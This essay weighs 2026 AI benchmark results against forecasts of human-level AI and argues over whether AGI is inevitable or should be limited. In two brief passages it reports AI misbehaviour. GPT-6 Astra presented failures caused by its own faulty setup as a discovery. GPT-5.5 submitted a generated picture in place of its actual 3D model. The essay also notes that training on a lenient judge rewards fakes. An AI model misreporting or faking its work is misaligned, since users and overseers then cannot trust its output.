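Someone impressed by a model's mathematics can estimate its ability at something else from the correlation between the two abilities. If both follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, a model that is z standard deviations above average in mathematics is expected to be r × z standard deviations above average in the other ability. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and only about one model in 740 would be three or more above average.

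Suppose a model is three standard deviations above average in mathematics.

| Correlation with the other skill | Expected level in the other skill | Range for 95% of such models | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 above average | 1.2 to 3.6 above | Under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 above average | 1.0 below to 2.8 above | 17% |

If the correlation is 0.8, the model is almost certainly very good at the other skill. If it is 0.3, the model is probably better at that skill than the average model, but there is about a one-in-six chance that it is worse. The average model may be much worse than a competent person.

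Most published correlations between benchmarks are closer to 0.8 than to 0.3, but some are much lower. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one dominant factor, but a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. At that correlation, the model would be expected to exceed the average by only 0.12 standard deviations. Few models have scores on both tests, so the estimate is rough. No one has measured the correlation between proving theorems and managing a hospital, because there is no accepted test of hospital management.

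When a model's ability at a task hasn't been measured, people often estimate it from their experience of other people. But the abilities that usually accompany mathematical skill in people come with a human body and upbringing, so a machine that is good at mathematics may not have them.

Correlations between abilities in older models may also mislead. Those models improved largely because developers made them bigger, which helped with almost everything. If a company now trains a model intensively on mathematics alone, its mathematics can improve while its other abilities stay the same. The strengths and weaknesses of a model family can also change quickly. Epoch AI's analysis, from around the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, found Claude models to be among those comparatively weak at advanced mathematics. A year later, a version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

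### Strong and weak results in the same year

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest edition of François Chollet's puzzles, and the first to be interactive. It puts a model into a small game without explaining the rules or the goal, so the model has to experiment, remember what happened and plan. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Scores are now far higher, but they depend on the software that connects the model to the game.

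| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | None reported |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, those for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal. In the current standard setup, a model can carry only its own notes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's internal reasoning and condenses long histories.

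Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and nobody designed them for the test. On that view, the 100% is a legitimate score. A person playing the game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move, so the standard setup partly measures how well a model copes with an artificial handicap. The standard setup is still better for comparing companies, because each model gets the same help.

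ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In these games, at least, the model learned from less practice than people did, although Chollet had long complained that machines need far more. But the adapted run cost $19,000, so it met the "better" part of the HLMI definition far more easily than the "more cheaply" part.

Small specialised programs have done surprisingly well on ARC's older, non-interactive puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the second edition after training from scratch. A fairly good score on those puzzles is therefore weak evidence of general ability. A perfect score on the interactive games is better evidence, especially if the same model also writes software and answers questions about history. That evidence is still limited, because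 the games are short and have definite endings.

OpenAI's figures for its own research are closer to Wang's prediction that AI will automate AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The results varied widely by type of task.

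| Research task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The second and fourth rows are from a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

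Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these rates don't measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect those choices. Researchers may have learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, which would overstate the improvement, or they may have grown confident enough to hand over harder ones, which would understate it.

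The agents are clearly valuable even though they often fail. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. But staff complained of sloppy work and poor judgement about which experiments were worth running. If AI research were an easier version of proving theorems, as Wang suggests, agents this capable should not fail at three-quarters of one kind of programming task. He could answer that OpenAI's agents are not the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that they fail because they lack know-how. The second explanation is hard to test until someone supplies the know-how and measures the difference.

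### Tests of paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

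The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in late 2025. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The rate rose quickly but was still low, and Fable 5 is older than the models that produced the November results. Even a perfect score would leave out a lot of work, because the index excludes physical labour, contact with clients and projects whose success takes a long time to judge.

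METR's software tasks were harder for AI when they took people longer, but these freelance projects were not. Agents could finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, yet they failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's time horizon alone to predict the share of freelance work that AI will do.

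In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried a similar test on their own jobs at Epoch AI. They gave models tasks such as planning a research project and designing a chart, and marked the results by the standards for staff. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the work was good enough to use without corrections. In November Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two newer ones that lead Epoch's index, and none met the staff standard either.

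While running an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A careful junior researcher would have suspected the setup first. The test is slightly harsher on AI than it looks, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do at the first attempt.

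An agent can meet 65% of the requirements and still complete almost no projects, because a client rejects a floor plan with one wall in the wrong place. If a project has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each with probability 0.9, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the probability rises to 0.99, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example suggests that the share of finished projects could stay low for years and then rise quickly without any sudden change in ability.

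### Why checkable answers help

Mathematics and programming suit present training methods because a computer can often check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. If the checker is a program, this can happen millions of times without a person checking the answers.

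Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. If it makes 500 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a proof checker such as Lean will identify any correct proof. Without a checker, there is no way to tell which of the 500 attempts are correct.

An unreliable checker is much less useful. If 1% of answers are good, and the checker accepts all of those but also one bad answer in ten, only about 9% of the answers it accepts will be good (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099)). The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it tried to replace the human judges of freelance work with an AI. The AI judge, which had been tuned on older models, estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects, while human judges put the figure at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive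 picture from an image generator in place of a view of its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, which requires computer skills that the agents themselves lack.

A model trained to please such a judge would learn to make more convincing fakes. Developers can hire people as judges, but that is slow and expensive, and in some fields even experts must wait years to learn whether an answer was right.

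Still, how easily work can be checked doesn't fully explain what AI does well or badly. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing code to run models for users, which involves plenty of automated testing, but did well at answering technical questions, where checking is harder. The code may have to fit into a large, changing system that the tests only partly cover.

### How far to trust the scores

A benchmark score supports a forecast about real work only if the test measures the ability that the work needs, which researchers call construct validity. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

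A model's test score can also rise more than its ability does. If the model saw the questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination, a high score may show only that it remembers them. Developers can tune a model to the style of a well-known test without seeing its questions, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a student for a college entrance exam. Sarma and colleagues find that models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, after which the benchmarks can no longer separate good models from better ones. They recommend questions that change every month and test sets that developers can't see. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private to prevent contamination.

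Even a well-protected test can be tidier than real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid work, including the Remote Labor Index, and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But each task in these tests comes with a clear brief and all the necessary files. An employee often has to find out what the task is, who has the files and whether the job is worth doing, so a model could score very highly without being able to replace an employee.

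The Riemann proof avoids most of these problems because Claude could not have memorised the answer and was not graded by a lenient judge. The proof is therefore unusually good evidence of Claude's mathematical ability, but weaker evidence of its reliability, since a company will announce a theorem its model proved and may not mention many others that the model failed to prove.

### Which forecasts the results support

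The results of 2026 strongly support forecasts that AI will solve many more problems that people have stated precisely and whose solutions a computer can check. OpenAI and Anthropic have both solved famous open problems of this kind, using different models, so this was not one lucky result. The same evidence supports forecasts of rapid progress in programming, at least where tests cover most of what the program has to do.

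Recent results give fairly good support for expecting AI to do a growing share of well-specified office work over the next year or two. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, and OpenAI's success rate on short research tasks doubled in seven months. Forecasts that extend these trends to 2030 have weaker support, because each trend rests on a few months of data and the remaining tasks may be harder than the ones AI can already do.

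The evidence for AGI as the LEAP panel defines it is weak. That definition requires beating excellent professionals in every office occupation, but in the best published result, an agent matched ordinary freelancers on only about one project in six. The evidence is also weak for Wang's forecast that AI will become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. The forecast may prove right, but so far the evidence comes mostly from fields where results are easy to check, and OpenAI's own researchers still supply most of the important ideas.

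None of these results supports Musk's claim that superintelligence already exists. They also don't directly support forecasts that HLMI will arrive within a few years, because HLMI includes physical work and robots still struggle in ordinary homes. AI might speed up robotics research enough to change that, but that is a further assumption, and the Riemann proof is not evidence for it.

The weak results don't show that AI has reached its limits either. In March 2026, leading models could not do ARC-AGI-3, a test that people could do. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on it.

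## Whether advanced AI is inevitable

In a 2024 University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The question didn't define AGI or, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out, give a date. Researchers could therefore agree whether they expected AGI in 300 years or a modest version of it next year. Some may also have taken "inevitable" to mean "very likely".

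Those who agreed were keener on fast development, which only 29% of the whole sample wanted. They were also less worried about hype and more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The survey can't show which attitude came first. Believing that AGI is coming may make people want it sooner, but enthusiasts may also be more willing to believe that it's coming.

The team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its main findings. That fairly describes half the sample, but the rest disagreed or took no side.

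### Three arguments for inevitability

One argument starts from the fact that human intelligence already exists. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine, meaning copy its workings on a computer.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
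4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. People who cite the brain as proof that AGI must come usually leave out the condition that there are no defeaters, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

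The brain is good evidence that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but weaker evidence that people can build it. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, yet physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s and no commercial power station runs on it. Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without planning, people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. But evolution took billions of years and operated across a whole planet.

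The argument from competition is about motives:

1. Whoever builds advanced AI first will gain great wealth or power.
2. Several companies and states are able to build it.
3. None of them can rely on the others to hold back.
4. Therefore one of them will build it.

Amodei relies on this in his case against a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. Only "infeasible" supports inevitability. Someone who thought nothing could stop AI would have little reason to argue that a pause is undesirable.

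Governments gave this argument some support in September. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The number of competitors matters too. Suppose ten developers could build AGI and each has an 80% chance of choosing not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Separate promises by individual companies are therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent AGI. But this doesn't show that AGI is inevitable, because the decisions need not be independent. A law or treaty can change all ten at once.

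The third argument extends a trend:

1. AI improves as developers use more computing power.
2. Computing power and investment will keep growing.
3. With enough computing power, AI will reach the human level.
4. Therefore AI will reach the human level.

As OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki is unusually well placed to judge whether computing power drives progress. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make as they scale up. He expects the present speed of progress to be sustainable until AI drives its own development. Investors are also betting that AI will reach that point. Recursive Superintelligence, a laboratory trying to build self-improving AI, has raised US$650 million, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*.

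But Pachocki's forecast applies only if AI development continues along its current path, and he wants people to make "a conscious choice" about whether it should. People decide how much to spend on AI, and they can change those decisions. Growth in spending also has limits. If the $300 billion a year that large technology companies spend on AI infrastructure doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion after five years, nearly a third of the American economy. Spending would have to slow well before then unless AI had already made the economy much bigger.

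### Arguments that it is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, reject the claim that human-level AI is possible at all. Their argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to reproduce what it does.
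3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can have human-level intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about modelling. Landgrebe and Smith point out that complex systems keep changing their own parts and rules, and behave differently in different surroundings. Past behaviour is therefore not a fair sample of future behaviour, and a program that learns from past examples will fail when circumstances change. They accept that computers can do well at narrow tasks where circumstances stay much the same.

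A machine can be intelligent without predicting exactly what a person will say next year, which nobody can do. Similarly, a weather model can simulate a realistic June in Paris even though it can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next June. An AI doctor would need to give good advice, but it wouldn't need to use the same words as a particular doctor.

Developers can also build systems they can't model. Pachocki writes that training produces a system whose overall behaviour people can't describe in terms they fully understand, yet OpenAI sells such systems. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. They could reply that producing good text is not the same as mastering a language, but then a machine might do most office work without mastering one. Their point about changing circumstances is more persuasive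 for jobs such as running a company through a crisis, where past cases may be a poor guide.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and her colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so that a machine could think like a human in principle. But they object to treating such a machine as inevitable, and offer a proof that training on data cannot produce one in practice.

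The proof begins with an imaginary engineer who, under ideal conditions, can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with the ways a person might respond. She wants a learning method that turns these examples into a program that behaves like a person. Van Rooij and her colleagues set a low standard for success, requiring only that the program choose human-like responses somewhat more often than it would by chance.

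They then suppose that a fast method exists, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Anyone with that method could also solve a puzzle about data from an unknown source. The task is to decide whether some short program fits the data perfectly or no short program does much better than chance, given that one of the two is true. The solver would run the learning method on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat chance, a short program must fit the data.

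This puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have none. If they are right, there is no fast method for solving the puzzle, and so none for learning to behave like a person.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. To solve the puzzle, the learning method has to work on data from any source, but the engineer needs it to work only on human behaviour.

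A short cipher program can scramble messages so well that someone who sees millions of them still can't work out the rule. No fast method can learn every rule of that kind, but human behaviour isn't designed to hide its rules. People in similar situations tend to do similar things, which gives a learning program patterns to learn from. If the hardness of the general problem ruled out learning human behaviour, it would also rule out learning to recognise cats in photographs, which neural networks have done well for more than a decade.

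Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Van Rooij and her colleagues would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that learning human behaviour is among the hard cases. They would also have to account for the fact that each learning system finds some kinds of pattern more easily than others. Nobody has shown that those tendencies suit all of human behaviour either, so his reply leaves open whether learning from data will be enough.

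### Technologies that people restricted or gave up

Someone can accept that human-level AI is possible but deny that it is inevitable, because people have held back from other technologies.

| Technology | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety rules in 1975 | Research resumed under rules that regulators later relaxed |
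| Biological weapons | The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banned them in 1972 | The Soviet Union signed the treaty but kept a large secret programme |
| Nuclear weapons | A 1968 treaty committed most states not to acquire them | Nine states have them |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after Dolly the sheep was born in 1996 | There has been no confirmed birth |
| Inherited changes to human genes | Many countries banned them | A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 and went to prison |

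Restraint in these cases was often incomplete but still made a large difference. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The DNA pause was short, and biologists agreed to it because they expected to resume their work once they knew how to do it safely. That pause is closer to what Amodei proposes than to a ban.

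The usual answer is that companies and governments have stronger reasons to continue with AI than they had with human cloning or biological weapons. Nobody was making billions from human cloning, and the United States could give up biological weapons easily because it had nuclear ones. AI already earns its developers a great deal of money and helps governments with cyberattacks and defence.

This difference is real, but people have also held back valuable technologies. A 2022 essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, during an energy crisis. Nuclear weapons are extremely useful to a state, yet most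 states that could build them have not.

However, Germany's decision didn't stop France or China from using nuclear power. To prevent AGI, restraint has to cover every developer capable of building it. Nuclear programmes are easier to police because they need large facilities that inspectors can find, and the biggest AI training runs also need rare chips and enormous data centres. But anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it like any other file. Developers are also learning to get more from the same computing power. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a member of METR's staff says that such efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. A limit based on the number of chips would therefore become less effective each year.

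Some people who consider AI unstoppable also want to keep China from getting it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If those restrictions can keep a country of 1.4 billion people years behind, governments have more control over AI than the competition argument implies. Amodei could reasonably answer that the restrictions can only delay a rival, and that no one is in a position to impose similar ones on the United States.

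### Attempts to ban or limit it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full wording, under which the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. More than 65,000 people had signed when the institute published *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

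The institute also polled Americans, and 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from this that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence, but that overstates the result, because the 95% must include people who had no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of support for the statement. Critics replied that advanced AI is inevitable. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the statement a "futile attempt" to halt technological progress.

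In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a US law to ban superintelligence. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. That definition would also have banned human-level AI, and perhaps some models already on sale. Under the definition in a later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI must exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

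Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. A company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, without which developers could move abroad. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress. The Democrats have since won control of both houses, but Trump still opposes broad restrictions, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

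Pachocki proposed a narrower limit on 22 November. He wants developers to agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

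and a lower score is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's models improved from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 recently, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. That sounds like a small gain, but OpenAI says that at around 0.76 its models began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics.

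A limit on perplexity alone would be incomplete, and Pachocki proposes combining it with other measurements. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what developers add later. Mowshowitz notes that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. A cap on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

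He gave no figure for the first limit and no date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). It is also unclear who would check that companies complied. The companies' main existing agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Amodei wants Congress to go further and set legal speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

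On the same day as Pachocki's proposal, Meta's Alexandr Wang criticised as "lazy" the thinking of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and see making it safe as the only problem, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Yet he began the same post by writing that "superintelligence is arriving". The next day, he explained that "this path is not inevitable" in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces.

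Wang's two claims are compatible if the "path" means handing control of society to AI. He seems to think that developers will soon be able to build superintelligence but can still choose what to do with that ability. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the path he criticises. He mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on serving customers instead of on self-improving AI. Meta's models trail those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so Meta would probably lose less from such a rule.

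### Likely but not inevitable

To estimate how likely human-level AI is by some date, such as 2100, a forecaster can multiply three probabilities: that it is possible by then, that people pursue it far enough if it is possible, and that they succeed if they do. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684, or about 68%.

Someone who accepts these numbers should expect human-level AI, but should also see almost a one-in-three chance that it doesn't arrive.

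| Possible | Pursued, if possible | Successful, if pursued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 97% |

The brain argument supports a high probability that advanced AI is possible, and the competition argument supports a high probability that people will pursue it. The trend argument supports a high probability that they will succeed, but only while they keep funding the work. For the overall probability to reach 99%, these three probabilities would have to average about 99.7%. The LEAP experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, which is also well short of inevitable.

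Someone who thinks advanced AI is inevitable can reply that the answer depends on the date, because developers need to succeed only once and so restraint has to hold every year. If restraint has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasts the 74 years to 2100 is 0.98⁷⁴, or about 22%. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the chance that restraint lasts is 69% to 2100 but only about 22% over 300 years. The claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that someone will build it soon. But the yearly risk could fall as inspectors gain experience, or rise as computing gets cheaper.

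### How belief in inevitability weakens restraint

Forecasts can help bring about what they predict, as Moore's Law did. The belief that nobody can stop AI may do the same by making restraint seem pointless. Suppose two companies must each choose between building a dangerous system and holding back. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
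|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company builds | 3 | 2 |

Each company does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from building, so holding back is better only if q is more than two-thirds.

An executive who puts q at 75% should hold back, because holding back has an expected payoff of 3 and building has one of 2.75. If she then becomes convinced that AGI is inevitable, she may lower q to 50%. Building now has the higher expected payoff, 2.5 against 2, although the dangers and rewards have not changed. Her rival can reason the same way, in which case both build and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would have got by holding back.

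Independent inspections could give each company good reason to trust the other. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, partly so that others can verify promises to slow down. But trust is enough only if the companies prefer joint restraint. If building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by building, no matter what it expected its rival to do, and only an enforced rule could stop them.

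OpenAI's position resembles the executive's. Pachocki writes that the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way for it to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't make greatly accelerating such research the right choice for the research community as a whole.

Individual employees can reason the same way. An engineer who is sure that someone will build AGI may see no harm in helping. But even if someone will, her work could make it arrive sooner or in the hands of a less careful company, and a delay of a few years might give safety researchers the time they need.

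Believing that AGI will never arrive can also weaken restraint, since a treaty against a machine nobody can build seems pointless. In the University College London survey, researchers who disagreed that AGI is inevitable hardly ever named existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

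## Whether human-level AI is a reasonable long-term objective

Human-level AI, like any long-term research objective, is reasonable to pursue if people can reach it, can tell whether they are getting closer, would gain enough from success to justify the spending and risk, and could not do more good by putting the same effort elsewhere. President Kennedy's plan to land a man on the Moon had a clear finish, and engineers could measure their progress towards it, but people still argue about whether it was the best use of the money.

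Someone can support research into how a machine could match people and still oppose building one. The research can produce knowledge even if nobody ever builds such a machine. Building one as soon as possible costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and people may be unable to undo the result.

### McCarthy's and Nilsson's defences

Nobody has shown that human-level AI is impossible, and the LEAP experts give AGI an 80% chance before 2100, which is good odds for a long-term goal. It is less clear how anyone would recognise progress towards it.

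John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth project, defended the goal in *The Future of AI* (2005). He wanted basic researchers to judge their work by how far it advanced human-level AI. He admitted that nobody could define the goal directly, but thought people could name abilities that machines still lacked, such as playing Go at master level and learning science from the internet. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it could only play Go, so a list of missing abilities can get shorter without machines becoming more general.

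McCarthy also complained in the 1990s that, because progress was slow, researchers were tempted to redefine AI so that people did the hardest parts of each task. This is a good argument for a distant goal, because a researcher who only has to improve this year's product may never work on the problems that every current product is designed to avoid.

Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* The test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides listed sample jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. He hoped for one general system rather than a separate machine for each job. It would have modest built-in abilities, and people could teach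 it to do any of the jobs, much as an employer trains a new recruit.

In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser considered this test more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which a robot passes by enrolling at a university and earning a degree. The more demanding test is also closer to what people want to know, since many graduates can't yet do a job.

But the score depends on what is counted. A machine that did nine-tenths of the tasks in every job, leaving the rest to people, would score zero. Counting workers instead of job titles would also change the result, because the United States employs many more cleaners than financial examiners. Jobs also change when machines arrive. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so comparing its abilities with theirs may be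 a poor guide to its usefulness. Online booking, for example, replaced much of the work of travel agents without imitating how they did it.

### Six objections to AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (a north-star goal is a single distant aim that guides a whole field). They argue that talk of AGI worsens six existing problems, which they call traps.

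One problem is the illusion of consensus. Researchers, companies and journalists all use the word AGI, so they seem to share an aim when they don't. People who study fairness in algorithms have the same difficulty but handle it better. They know that the mathematical definitions of fairness conflict and reflect different values, so they can argue about those values openly.

People may also treat a choice about values as purely technical, a mistake that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call presuming value-neutrality. They give the example of "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as

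Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the machine's expected reward there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Caring for a sick child takes a very long description, so it counts for almost nothing. This weighting may suit a mathematical theory, but it is a poor guide to the abilities people should want in a machine.

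Vague goals also encourage bad science. One research team presented its model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without establishing that this ability is what we call imagination in people. When researchers don't say in advance what would count against a claim, they can interpret almost any result as support for it.

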